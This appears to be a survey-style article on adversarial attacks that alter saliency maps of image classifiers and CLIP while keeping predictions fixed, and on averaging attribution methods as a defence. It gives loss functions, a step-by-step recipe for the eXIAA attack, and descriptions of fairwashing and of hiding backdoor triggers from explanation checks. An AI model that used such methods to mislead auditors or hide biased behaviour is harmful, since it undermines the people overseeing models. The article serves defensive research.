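# Combining explanation methods to protect saliency maps from manipulation

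## Saliency maps, the methods that make them, and who might tamper with them

A saliency map, or heatmap, scores each feature of an input by its importance to one prediction of a machine-learning model. In an image the features are usually pixels, and the map appears as a layer of colour over the picture. An attacker can alter the map by changing the pixels by amounts too small to see, chosen so that the model's label stays the same. For example, a classifier might label a photograph "dog" both before and after such a change, while the heatmap shifts from the dog to the grass and fence behind it. Someone who saw only the second heatmap would wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises dogs by their surroundings.

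In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made such a pair from a photograph of a dog. The network's answer stayed the same, but the map changed to resemble one computed from a photograph of a cat. In their survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) call this the most common attack on explanations of image classifiers.

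An attribution method computes a saliency map from a model and an input. Developers use these methods to check whether a model has learned the right thing. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, describes a well-known case in which a classifier that seemed to recognise horses was reacting to a horse photographer's watermark. Auditors and scientists also use attribution methods, and a judge might use them to find out why a system advises against bail.

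Heatmaps are hard to check because nobody has a correct map to compare them with. Making one would require knowing how the model arrives at its answers. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that a viewer who sees an odd map cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is flawed. They also cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without looking at the explanation closely. A false map can therefore lead people to reject a sound model or accept a bad one.

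### How the methods compute their scores

Attribution methods use different information from the model, and this determines what an attacker has to interfere with. Some use gradients, some use the activations inside the network, and some alter the input and measure only how the output changes. Below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for the class in question on input $x$, and $x_i$ is one pixel.

The plain gradient method computes $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes when pixel $i$ changes slightly, and usually takes the absolute value. It needs one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses. The resulting maps tend to look scattered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that a pixel can matter a great deal and still get a value near zero if the function is flat at that point. SmoothGrad, a variant, averages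 these maps over noisy copies of the input.

Guided backpropagation changes one step of that backward pass. Many image networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. At each ReLU, the method sets negative components of the gradient to zero, so that only positive signals travel back to the pixels. A well-known objection is that the resulting maps hardly depend on the model. Sarpong and Commey report that when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random values, the guided backpropagation maps looked much the same as before. Such maps might also stay steady under some attacks, so steadiness alone doesn't show that an explanation is good.

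Integrated gradients measures importance against a baseline input $x'$, often an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image, collects the gradient at each step (20 to 300 steps in practice), and multiplies the average by the distance that the pixel has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is the gradient for pixel $i$ at the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the image. The scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, the output for the image minus the output for the baseline.

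Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the activations and weights of every layer to distribute the class score from the output back to the input pixels. It works backward one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed. The total stays constant from layer to layer, and the shares that reach the pixels form the saliency map.

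Grad-CAM uses both activations and gradients. The activations of the last convolutional layer form a stack of small grids that still follow the rough layout of the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the grids together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The maps are smooth and coarse, and they depend on the class being explained. For one photograph of a dog and a cat, Noppel shows that the map for "labrador" highlights the dog and the map for "tabby cat" highlights the cat.

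Occlusion slides a blank patch across the image and records how far the class score falls at each position. The score falls most when the patch covers the most important region. This method doesn't require access to the network's internals.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides the image into segments, greys out random selections of them, and records the model's score for each altered image. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from which segments are present, giving more influence to altered images that are close to the original. The linear model's weights are the explanation. By default, LIME queries the model being explained about 2,000 times.

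Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. To explain a prediction, the method adds features one at a time, in every possible order, and uses reference values for those not yet added. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it is added. Computing the values exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, which is more than a million for 20 features, so software such as SHAP estimates them from a sample.

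The first five methods are white-box, meaning they need access to the model's internals, and the last three are black-box, meaning they need only its outputs. Researchers also use these terms for attackers, so a white-box attacker, who knows the model's weights, may be attacking a black-box method.

These eight methods overlap. In a ReLU network without bias terms, one common form of LRP gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the pixel value, and the most general version of SHAP is LIME with a particular choice of weights. But the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that both explanations rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

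Such disagreement can arise without anyone making a mistake. In their example, a model multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and the input is $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each feature a score of one half. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives the first feature zero and the second feature one, because only the second feature has changed. Both results are correct for the baseline used. A defender therefore cannot infer tampering just because two methods disagree about a prediction.

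### What an attacker can change, and why

In *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks on explanations, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) first classify attackers by what they can alter. Input manipulation changes the image but not the model. The change must usually stay below a fixed size so that people do not notice it. Model manipulation changes the weights or replaces the model. The attacker must keep the accuracy close to the original's, or make the new model agree with the old one on nearly every input, because otherwise a routine test before deployment would expose the change. System manipulation gives the attacker control over everything, including the code that produces the explanation. Combining methods cannot help against this last attacker, who can fake every map the defender requests.

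In the later dissertation, Noppel adds that an attacker could also tamper with the training data, though this approach is largely unexplored. In one experiment described there, poisoned data shifted a model's explanations in some settings, but the attack failed when the victim trained on a different model of graphics card.

Attacks also differ in their goal, and each type suits a different kind of person. A prediction-preserving attack changes only the explanation. An explanation-preserving attack changes the prediction while keeping the explanation looking normal. A dual attack changes both.

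A firm with a discriminatory model has a motive to manipulate the model's explanations while keeping its predictions. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes an adversary who wants to deploy a biased classifier for decisions such as parole, bail or credit, but must first let customers and regulators query it. Approval is unlikely if the explanations show that race or gender drives the output. Manipulating explanations to hide such bias is usually called fairwashing, and a 2026 survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, counts it among the field's most significant findings. Some versions leave the unfair model unchanged and manipulate the system around it. Noppel and Wressnegger describe one in which the attacker trains a set of fair-looking substitute models, finds the one whose prediction is closest to the real model's, and provides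 that substitute's explanation.

An attacker trying to evade a security system needs to change the model's prediction while keeping the saliency map looking innocent. One way to change the prediction is a backdoor, a hidden association that makes the model give the attacker's chosen label whenever a small pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The map normally highlights the trigger as important, and some defences look for it there. An attacker who can keep the map looking ordinary can evade these defences. With a dual attack, the attacker could also make the map highlight a harmless part of the image, giving the analyst a false reason for the incorrect label.

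The motive is least obvious for the two dog photographs, where the attacker alters the image so that the map changes but the label does not. Noppel and Wressnegger suggest that the aim could be to distract an analyst. Dombrowski and colleagues worry about a doctor who relies on the map when making a clinical decision, and one can imagine someone wanting to discredit a diagnostic system that works. Researchers have nevertheless studied input manipulation more than any other form. Their results can be applied only cautiously to the dishonest firm, which has far more freedom than someone making small changes to pixels.

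Attackers also differ in how specific a result they need. A targeted attack tries to produce a particular map, such as the cat's in the example above. An untargeted attack tries to move the explanation as far as possible from the original, and many different maps can achieve this. Some attacks fall between the two because their target depends on the input, such as one that inverts each map so that the important regions look unimportant.

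Attackers also differ in whether they know all or only some of the following: the model's weights, its architecture, the attribution method and that method's settings. A defence that combines methods depends most on whether the attacker knows which methods the defender will use. An attacker who expects both a plain gradient map and a Grad-CAM map can prepare an image for both, but if the attacker prepares only for the gradient map, the defender may detect the manipulation by also computing a Grad-CAM map.

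### Measuring how far apart two maps are

To say that an attack succeeded or a defence held, researchers need a number for how alike two maps are. Different methods produce scores on different scales, so Dombrowski and colleagues first rescale each map to make its scores sum to one. Three measures recur in the experiments. For two maps $a$ and $b$ with $d$ pixels:

- Mean squared error is the average squared difference between matching pixels, $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2$. Zero means identical maps.
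- Pearson correlation measures whether the two maps rise and fall together. It runs from 1 (one map is a stretched or shifted copy of the other) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (one is high exactly where the other is low).
- Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ most important pixels that the maps have in common, whatever their exact scores.

Dombrowski and colleagues also use the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast instead of single pixels.

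A five-pixel image is enough to show how these measures can give different results. The table compares an original map with three altered ones.

| Map | Scores of pixels 1 to 5 | Mean squared error | Pearson correlation | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Flattened | 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 | 0.0106 | 0.98 | 2 of 2 |
| Displaced | 0.30, 0.18, 0.27, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.0088 | 0.71 | 1 of 2 |
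| Reversed | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.0650 | −0.91 | 0 of 2 |

The reversed map scores worst on all three measures, but the measures rank the other two maps differently. The flattened map keeps every pixel in its original order, and a person would read it the same way as the original. The displaced map wrongly puts pixel 3 among the top two, yet it has the lower mean squared error, because the loss of contrast adds more to that error than the change of order does. Combining explanations by averaging maps that differ also flattens them, so a change in mean squared error after averaging may be partly due to flatness as well as to any real resistance to manipulation.

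The result also depends on whether the researcher compares the attacked map with the target map or with the original. Suppose the attacker wanted the reversed map but obtained only the displaced one. Its correlation with the target is −0.85, so by the first comparison the attack has failed badly. By the second, it has done some damage, because one of the original map's two most important pixels has dropped out of the top two.

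### Several methods against one attacker

Baniecki and Biecek present combining several explanations as a simple defence. In their illustration, an attacker alters a guided backpropagation map, but the plain average of the maps from three other methods is more resistant. They say this is because the attacker targeted a single method.

That reason depends on two assumptions. The first is that transfer, the degree to which an attack made against one method also misleads another, is low. The defence gains little if the same altered image fools all the methods. The second is that the attacker does not know about the combination, or cannot exploit that knowledge. An attacker who does know can attempt a joint attack, which optimises the manipulation against all the methods at once or against their average. Are several methods together harder to mislead than one, and are they still harder when the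 attacker knows which methods they are?

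## Small image changes that keep the label and redraw the map

Combining attribution methods is worthwhile only if a single method is easy to manipulate. Dombrowski and colleagues, who made the two dog photographs, attacked six methods one at a time and succeeded against all of them.

### Steering a map towards a chosen target

The attack searches for an altered image $x_{adv}$ that makes the following loss as small as possible:

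$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h(x_{adv}) - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x_{adv}) - g(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $g(x)$ is the list of the network's outputs for all classes, $h(x_{adv})$ is the map of the altered image, and $h^t$ is the target map. The number $\gamma$ sets how heavily changes to the outputs are penalized. The first term is zero when the altered image's map matches the target exactly, and the second is zero when the outputs haven't changed. An alteration that keeps the label "dog" but halves the network's confidence therefore still increases the second term.

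The search uses gradient descent on the pixels. At each step it computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and clips the values to the valid range. The search took 1,500 steps for most methods. The attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient, so the attack is white-box.

Gradient descent runs into a difficulty here. To improve the map, the search must know how the map would change with each pixel. A gradient map already consists of first derivatives of the network's score, so its rate of change is a second derivative. A ReLU's graph is two straight pieces, and the second derivative of a straight line is zero. The first term of the loss therefore gives the search no direction, however far the map is from the target. Dombrowski and colleagues get round this by replacing each ReLU, during the search only,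 with a smooth function called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

For large $\beta$ the curve follows the ReLU closely but bends gradually at zero, so it has a usable second derivative. During most searches they raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100. They then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network, which a defender would be using.

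The main experiment used VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, and photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Each run used two random images, one to compute the target map and the other to alter, with 100 altered images per method. The methods were plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, a form of backpropagation that multiplies the network's weights by learned patterns. Every altered image kept its label, and the median change in the output was on the order of $10^{-3}$ for all methods. The new maps closely resembled their targets by mean squared error, correlation and structural similarity. Similar attacks worked on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and on a VGG-16 trained on the much smaller images of CIFAR-10.

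Each search targeted one method, so the experiment produced a separate altered image for each. It shows that none of the six methods is safe alone. It does not test whether one image could fool all six, because the loss above covers only one method at a time.

### Moving relevance without choosing the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had already attacked saliency maps with looser aims. Their attacker may change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount, must keep the label, and pursues one of three goals. A top-k attack lowers the scores of the pixels that were originally most important. A mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position. A region attack, which Ghorbani and colleagues call "targeted", raises the total score inside an area the attacker picks.

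In one example, the region attack moved the focus of the map from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. The attacker chose the cloud but could not control the pattern of scores inside or outside it. Dombrowski and colleagues' loss compares the map with the target pixel by pixel, which gives the attacker much finer control. In one of their examples, the target map came from an image of the sentence "this explanation was manipulated".

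The two attacks also differ in how they preserve the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues require only that the label stay the same, although they report that confidence did not change significantly either. Dombrowski and colleagues penalize any change in the output. When the output changes along with the map, the new map may reflect a real change in how the network processes the image. The penalty makes that explanation much harder to defend.

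Ghorbani and colleagues tested the top-k and mass-centre attacks on 512 correctly classified ImageNet images, using SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. They attacked plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP that scores neurons by how much their activations differ from those for a reference input. Both attacks changed the maps far more than random noise of the same size did, and integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

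The noise also displaced a surprising number of top pixels. Randomly moving every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels (on the usual scale of 0 to 255) left, on average, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000 for all three methods. The overall shape of the maps changed little. A low top-k overlap is therefore weak evidence of an attacker's skill unless the experiment also reports the effect of noise.

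Part of their explanation is the number of pixels. Take a model that forms one weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a curve. Suppose the weights are equal in size and their squares sum to one. If the attacker shifts each of $d$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the weighted sum moves by $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. That is about $55\epsilon$ for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and $388\epsilon$ for a typical ImageNet input with 150,528, and CIFAR-10 images were indeed harder to attack. But in this simple model all the saliency scores grow or shrink by the same factor, so a map rescaled to sum to one would not change. To change the rescaled map, the attacker needs a gradient that changes direction.

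### How a gradient map can turn around in one small step

The model $f(a, b) = \max(a, b)$, which returns the larger of its two features, has such a gradient. A ReLU network can compute this function exactly, as $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$.

At the input $(1.00, 0.99)$, the output is 1.00. A slight change in $a$ changes the output by the same amount, and a slight change in $b$ has no effect, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(0.99, 1.00)$, the output is still 1.00, but only a slight change in $b$ affects it, so the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Each feature has changed by 0.01 and the prediction has stayed the same, but all the importance has moved from $a$ to $b$. Shapley values barely change between these two points.

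Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one particular input, both before and after the attack. They attribute the fragility to the network, whose sensitivity changes abruptly between neighbouring inputs. The viewer's mistake is to treat a measurement at one input as a general account of what the network relies on.

A deep ReLU network has many points where a unit switches on or off. The gradient is constant between these points and jumps at each one. An attacker who can adjust thousands of pixels can look for a combination of switches that produces the desired saliency map and leaves the output unchanged.

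### Curvature, and a bound on how far the map can move

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All the inputs for which the network gives exactly the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. An attacker who holds the output fixed moves along this surface. If the surface curves sharply, even a small move can change the gradient's direction a lot, whereas the direction hardly changes if the surface is nearly flat.

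The surface $\max(a, b) = 1$ is an L-shaped line with its corner at $(1, 1)$. The inputs $(1.00, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1.00)$ lie on either side of the corner, only 0.02 apart along the line, but the gradient turns by 90 degrees between them. The entire turn happens at the corner, where the curvature is infinite.

Softplus rounds off the corner, and this makes a bound possible. For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

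$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0) \rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $p$ is the original input and $p_0$ is a nearby input with exactly the same output.
- $h(p)$ is the gradient of the predicted class's score at $p$, rescaled to length one. The left side is the straight-line distance between the two rescaled maps.
- $d_g(p, p_0)$ is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path from $p$ to $p_0$ along the surface of constant output.
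- $\lambda_{max}$ is the strongest curvature, in either direction, that the surface has anywhere in the neighbourhood of $p$.
- $\beta$ is the sharpness of the softplus functions.
- $C$ is a positive constant that depends on the network's weights.

The theorem also assumes that the part of the surface near $p$ is in one piece and that the gradient's length there is at least some positive number $c$.

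The proof first shows that the network's second derivatives are at most $\beta$ times a sum of products of the sizes of the weight matrices. Dividing this limit by $c$ gives a limit on curvature, which is how much the perpendicular direction turns per unit of distance. Multiplying the curvature limit by the length of the path then limits the total turn.

Replacing the ReLU in the two-feature example with softplus shows how the bound behaves. The table compares the same two inputs for several values of $\beta$, and its last column uses this model's exact maximum curvature, $\beta/\sqrt{2}$.

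| Model | Output at both inputs | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | Distance between rescaled maps | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | none |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 1.00 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 1.06 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 1.69 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

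The bound is tight with two features but probably very loose for a network such as VGG-16, because $C$ multiplies together the sizes of many weight matrices and grows further where the gradient is small. The geodesic distance can also be much larger than the visible difference between two images, since the surface may wind back and forth between them. The theorem covers only gradient maps and changes that leave the output exactly constant. It is useful in practice because a defender can control the factor $\beta$.

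Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a defence, which they call β-smoothing. The defender leaves the model unchanged but computes its maps from a copy that uses softplus in place of ReLU, with a small $\beta$ of around one. A drawback is that the map then explains a somewhat different function from the model's. In the bottom row of the table, the smoothed copy gives 1.69 where the model gives 1.00.

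They also tested an adaptive attack, running the search directly against the smoothed maps with $\beta = 0.8$. The resulting maps were further from their targets than in the attacks on unsmoothed methods, although the changes to the images were as large or larger. This comparison doesn't show how much of the original map remained, because it only measures distance from the target. Adding noise to the input smooths maps in a similar way, and training can smooth the network itself.

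### Attackers who see only predictions and maps

Keeping a model's weights secret is not enough to prevent these attacks. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) showed this with AttaXAI, an attack that uses nearly the same loss as Dombrowski and colleagues but never computes a gradient through the network. In each round, it makes many randomly perturbed copies of the image, queries the system for the outputs and map of each, and shifts the image towards the copies with the lowest loss. The attack was limited to 50,000 queries per image.

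The experiment used 100 pairs of images for each combination of four pretrained models and five attribution methods. The labels never changed. Plain gradients were always the easiest to manipulate or tied for easiest. Guided backpropagation was the hardest to manipulate on VGG-16 and MobileNet but among the easiest on Inception, so its apparent robustness depends on the network.

The errors Vitrack Tamam and colleagues report look tiny but are hard to interpret. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the mean squared error between the achieved map and the target was $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$, and its square root, $2.8 \times 10^{-5}$, gives the typical error per pixel. If the maps sum to one over 224 × 224 pixels, this is larger than the average score of about $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$. The researchers judge the maps essentially identical to the eye and remark that a smaller distance does not always make an attack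 more convincing.

The newer attack eXIAA, from Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, does away with the long search. It too needs only predictions and explanations, along with a stock of other images, and it alters the image in a single step:

1. Find the class that the model considers second most likely for the original image, for example "cat" for a photograph of a dog.
2. From the stock, take the image that the model assigns to that class with the highest confidence.
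3. Compute this second image's saliency map and select a share $k$ of its features, starting with those that have the highest positive scores.
4. Blend those features into the original at the same positions, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0.03 and 0.15.

Pesce and colleagues tested this untargeted attack on ImageNet with ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They measured the total absolute change in the map as a percentage of the original map's total, and used random Gaussian noise as a baseline. The table gives their results for $\alpha = 0.06$, with the noise figure after the slash.

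| Model and method | Map change, k = 1% | Map change, k = 20% | Confidence change, k = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain gradients | 34.0% / 30.3% | 68.9% / 58.3% | 3.3 / 1.3 points |
| ResNet-18, integrated gradients | 21.8% / 25.1% | 71.5% / 63.0% | 3.2 / 1.3 points |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 17.8% / 21.8% | 66.9% / 58.1% | 3.2 / 1.3 points |
| ViT-B16, plain gradients | 37.2% / 16.6% | 84.7% / 49.2% | 2.1 / 0.7 points |
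| ViT-B16, integrated gradients | 23.8% / 8.2% | 76.8% / 33.1% | 3.5 / 0.7 points |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 45.4% / 21.6% | 129.3% / 68.7% | 3.3 / 0.7 points |

On the transformer, the attack changes the maps about twice as much as noise does, or more. On ResNet-18 the advantage is slight, and for two of the three methods noise changes the maps more when $k$ is small. The attack also disturbs the prediction more than noise of the same strength. When the two are matched by their effect on the prediction instead, the advantage on ResNet-18 disappears. With plain gradients and $k = 20\%$, the attack at $\alpha = 0.03$ changes the map by 56.4% and the confidence by 1.5 points, while noise at $\alpha = 0.06$ changes them by 58.3% and 1.3 points. Pesce and colleagues answer that their attack gets the same effect from a fainter blend, which should be harder to notice. But the noisy images stay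 closer to the originals at equal $\alpha$, by their own structural similarity scores.

Doubling every score in a map would register as a 100% change under this measure, even though every pixel would keep its rank. The results also include average changes in confidence but not a count of flipped labels, and an attack that blends in features of the second most likely class could well flip some. So eXIAA shows that an attacker with few resources can disturb a map considerably, but it gives far less control over the map than Dombrowski and colleagues had.

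Pesce and colleagues attacked the three methods separately, and neither they nor Vitrack Tamam and colleagues tried attacking an ensemble. Both attacks use the explanation that the system returns, so they could be tried on an ensemble without modification, and the attacker would not need to know which methods went into the combined map. Keeping the list of methods secret would therefore give little protection if the search still works on the combination.

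### Newer methods on medical images

The methods have improved since 2019. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) ran a top-k attack on ten attribution methods and eight networks. The images were skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays, and no pixel could change by more than 2/255 of its range. They attacked each method separately, on 100 images.

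The differences were large. On the standard vision transformer, ViT, the structural similarity between the maps before and after the attack was 0.92 to 1.00 for AttnLRP, a version of LRP for such networks, and 0.27 to 0.59 for LibraGrad, a gradient method, depending on the dataset. A score near 1 can mean that the method is stable or that this particular attack was ineffective against it, and 100 steps of one attack are not enough to tell which.

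For convolutional networks, SmoothGrad did best overall. On ResNet-50 and the skin images, its similarity score was 0.62 under attack, against 0.29 for plain gradients. The score was also 0.61 or 0.62 after contrast reduction, JPEG compression and speckle noise, so the attack changed the maps no more than routine image handling did. Some of the remaining difference between maps may come from SmoothGrad's random sampling.

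The results here also depended on the measure. Repetto and colleagues introduced a score that blurs both maps slightly before comparing them, so that relevance on neighbouring pixels counts as agreement. Plain gradients scored 0.75 by this measure on the same skin images, almost level with SmoothGrad's 0.78, because the attack had scrambled the relevance of individual pixels but left much of it in roughly the same places.

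### Explanation maps of vision-language models

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, turns an image and a phrase into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how well they align. It classifies a photograph by picking the best-matching phrase from a list. Comparing each patch of the image with a phrase and colouring the patches by similarity also produces a kind of saliency map, without a separate attribution method.

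*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) describes X-Shift, an attack on these maps. In one example, CLIP still labels a picture "bench" while the map moves towards "ground". The loss has four terms. The main term raises the similarity between a few image patches and the attacker's target phrase, and lowers it for the other patches. The remaining terms preserve the original label, make patches match the target phrase better than any other phrase, and keep the map sharply peaked. After each gradient step, the attack keeps only the largest pixel changes and undoes the others. Babadi and Karimipour call it a grey-box attack, but it needs gradients from the model, which an attacker can compute for CLIP because its weights are public.

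They tested three versions of CLIP on three image collections and compared the top patches before and after the attack using intersection over union, which is the number of shared patches divided by the number that appear in either set. In the table, the figure in brackets is the approximate top-k overlap that this implies.

| Images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.49 (66%) | 0.45 (62%) | 0.55 (71%) |
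| MS-COCO | 0.61 (76%) | 0.56 (71%) | 0.58 (74%) |
| Flickr30k | 0.84 (91%) | 0.87 (93%) | 0.73 (84%) |

These effects are modest for an attack meant to redirect the map. Even on ImageNet, about two thirds of the top patches stayed in place, and on Flickr30k nearly all of them did. The selected pictures show shifts much larger than the average.

The evidence that predictions survive is also weaker than it seems. Babadi and Karimipour report that no class probability changed by more than 0.004, but in their comparison with ordinary attacks on CLIP's predictions, changes of about 0.0015 were enough to flip the label. The X-Shift images in that comparison did keep their labels, with changes of 0.0003. Another doubt comes from an experiment in which they dropped the main map-shifting term from the loss. The intersection over union was then 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the full loss. Lower values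 mean a larger shift, so removing the term moved the top patches more, although Babadi and Karimipour interpret these numbers the opposite way.

Babadi and Karimipour did not test an ensemble either, but they do show the maps that ScoreCAM, RISE and a gradient-based method produce for the altered images. All three maps drift, though they give no figures for how much. They say these methods give diffuse, unreliable maps for CLIP even on clean images, so a defender who wanted to combine explanations for such a model would have few good ones to start from.

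## The averaged map and the reasons it might resist attack

The simplest way to combine attribution methods is to average their maps. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, proposed such an average to make explanations more accurate and harder to manipulate. They borrowed the idea from machine-learning ensembles, which average several predictors so that some of their errors cancel. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) presented the defence on its own.

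The attacker knows the network's weights and can alter the input but not the network. In one of the paper's two scenarios, the attacker doesn't know which attribution method the defender uses and so prepares the image for a different one. In the other, the attacker knows which methods go into the average, and in what proportions, and attacks the combined map directly. In the paper's experiments, the average withstood this direct attack better than single methods did. Some of the possible reasons for this are much more convincing than others.

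### From several maps to one

Rieger and Hansen call their average AGG-Mean. The defender computes it in three steps:

1. Compute a saliency map of the same prediction with each of $J$ methods.
2. Rescale each map so that its scores sum to one.
3. At each pixel, take the plain mean of the $J$ scores.

Without the rescaling, a method with large raw scores would dominate the result. The equal weights reflect an assumption that all the methods are equally good. Averaging leaves the network unchanged, which Rieger and Hansen count as an advantage over β-smoothing, where the map is computed from a modified copy of the network.

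The 2019 paper also contains a variant, AGG-Var, which lowers the score of a pixel when the methods disagree about it:

$$E_{\text{AGG-Var}} = \frac{\bar{E}}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the averaged map, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the $J$ scores at each pixel, and $\epsilon$ is an important constant that prevents division by very small numbers. In the following example with three methods and three pixels, the AGG-Var rows again sum to one to allow comparison.

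| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Method B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Method C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| AGG-Mean | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| AGG-Var, ε = 0 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| AGG-Var, ε = 10 times the mean deviation | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

With $\epsilon = 0$, pixel 2 drops to last place because the methods disagree about it most. Rieger and Hansen used the larger constant, ten times the mean deviation over the whole dataset, which makes AGG-Var almost the same as AGG-Mean. At that setting, a pixel with twice the usual disagreement loses only about a sixth of its score relative to a pixel on which all methods agree.

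They left AGG-Var out of their attack tests, so their evidence about attacks covers only AGG-Mean. Attacking AGG-Var would mean optimising an expression with the same quantities in the numerator and denominator, which they considered computationally undesirable. They acknowledge that this makes things difficult for an attacker but say that it also makes the defence much harder to evaluate.

### Why the average has a smaller error than its typical member

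Rieger and Hansen support the average with a short proof. They suppose that each image has a "true" saliency map $\hat{E}$, and define a method's error as the squared distance between its map $E_j$ and $\hat{E}$. The difference between the two maps splits into two parts:

$$E_j - \hat{E} = (E_j - \bar{E}) + (\bar{E} - \hat{E})$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the methods produces a cross term, which contains the average of $E_j - \bar{E}$. That average is zero, because the maps' deviations from their own mean cancel. What remains is

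$$\lVert \bar{E} - \hat{E} \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j - \hat{E} \rVert^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j - \bar{E} \rVert^2$$

The error of the averaged map equals the average error of the individual maps minus the disagreement among them. Disagreement can't be negative, so the averaged map's error is never larger than the average error, and it is smaller whenever the maps differ.

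This is an old result about ensembles of predictors. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, trace it to Krogh and Vedelsby in 1994 and remark that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work. The result holds for squared error and a plain mean, so it doesn't cover AGG-Var.

It also compares the mean with the average member, which may be a low standard. Suppose the true map of a two-pixel image is (0.7, 0.3). One method returns exactly that, and another returns (0.3, 0.7), with an error of 0.32. Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.08. This is half the average error of 0.16, as the formula requires, but the accurate method alone would have served the defender better. Disagreement is not useful in itself, because a bad method can increase it while also raising the average error. For this reason, Wood and colleagues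 argue that people who build ensembles should manage diversity as a trade-off, not maximise it.

### Accuracy on five networks

On ImageNet, the averaged map did at least as well as the best of the maps it combines. The test comes from another paper, *IROF* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020). It divides each image into about 300 segments, ranks them by the relevance the map assigns, and replaces them one at a time, most relevant first, with the dataset's mean colour. If the map has found the important regions, the class score falls quickly. The result is the percentage of the area that lies above the class score's curve, so higher is better.

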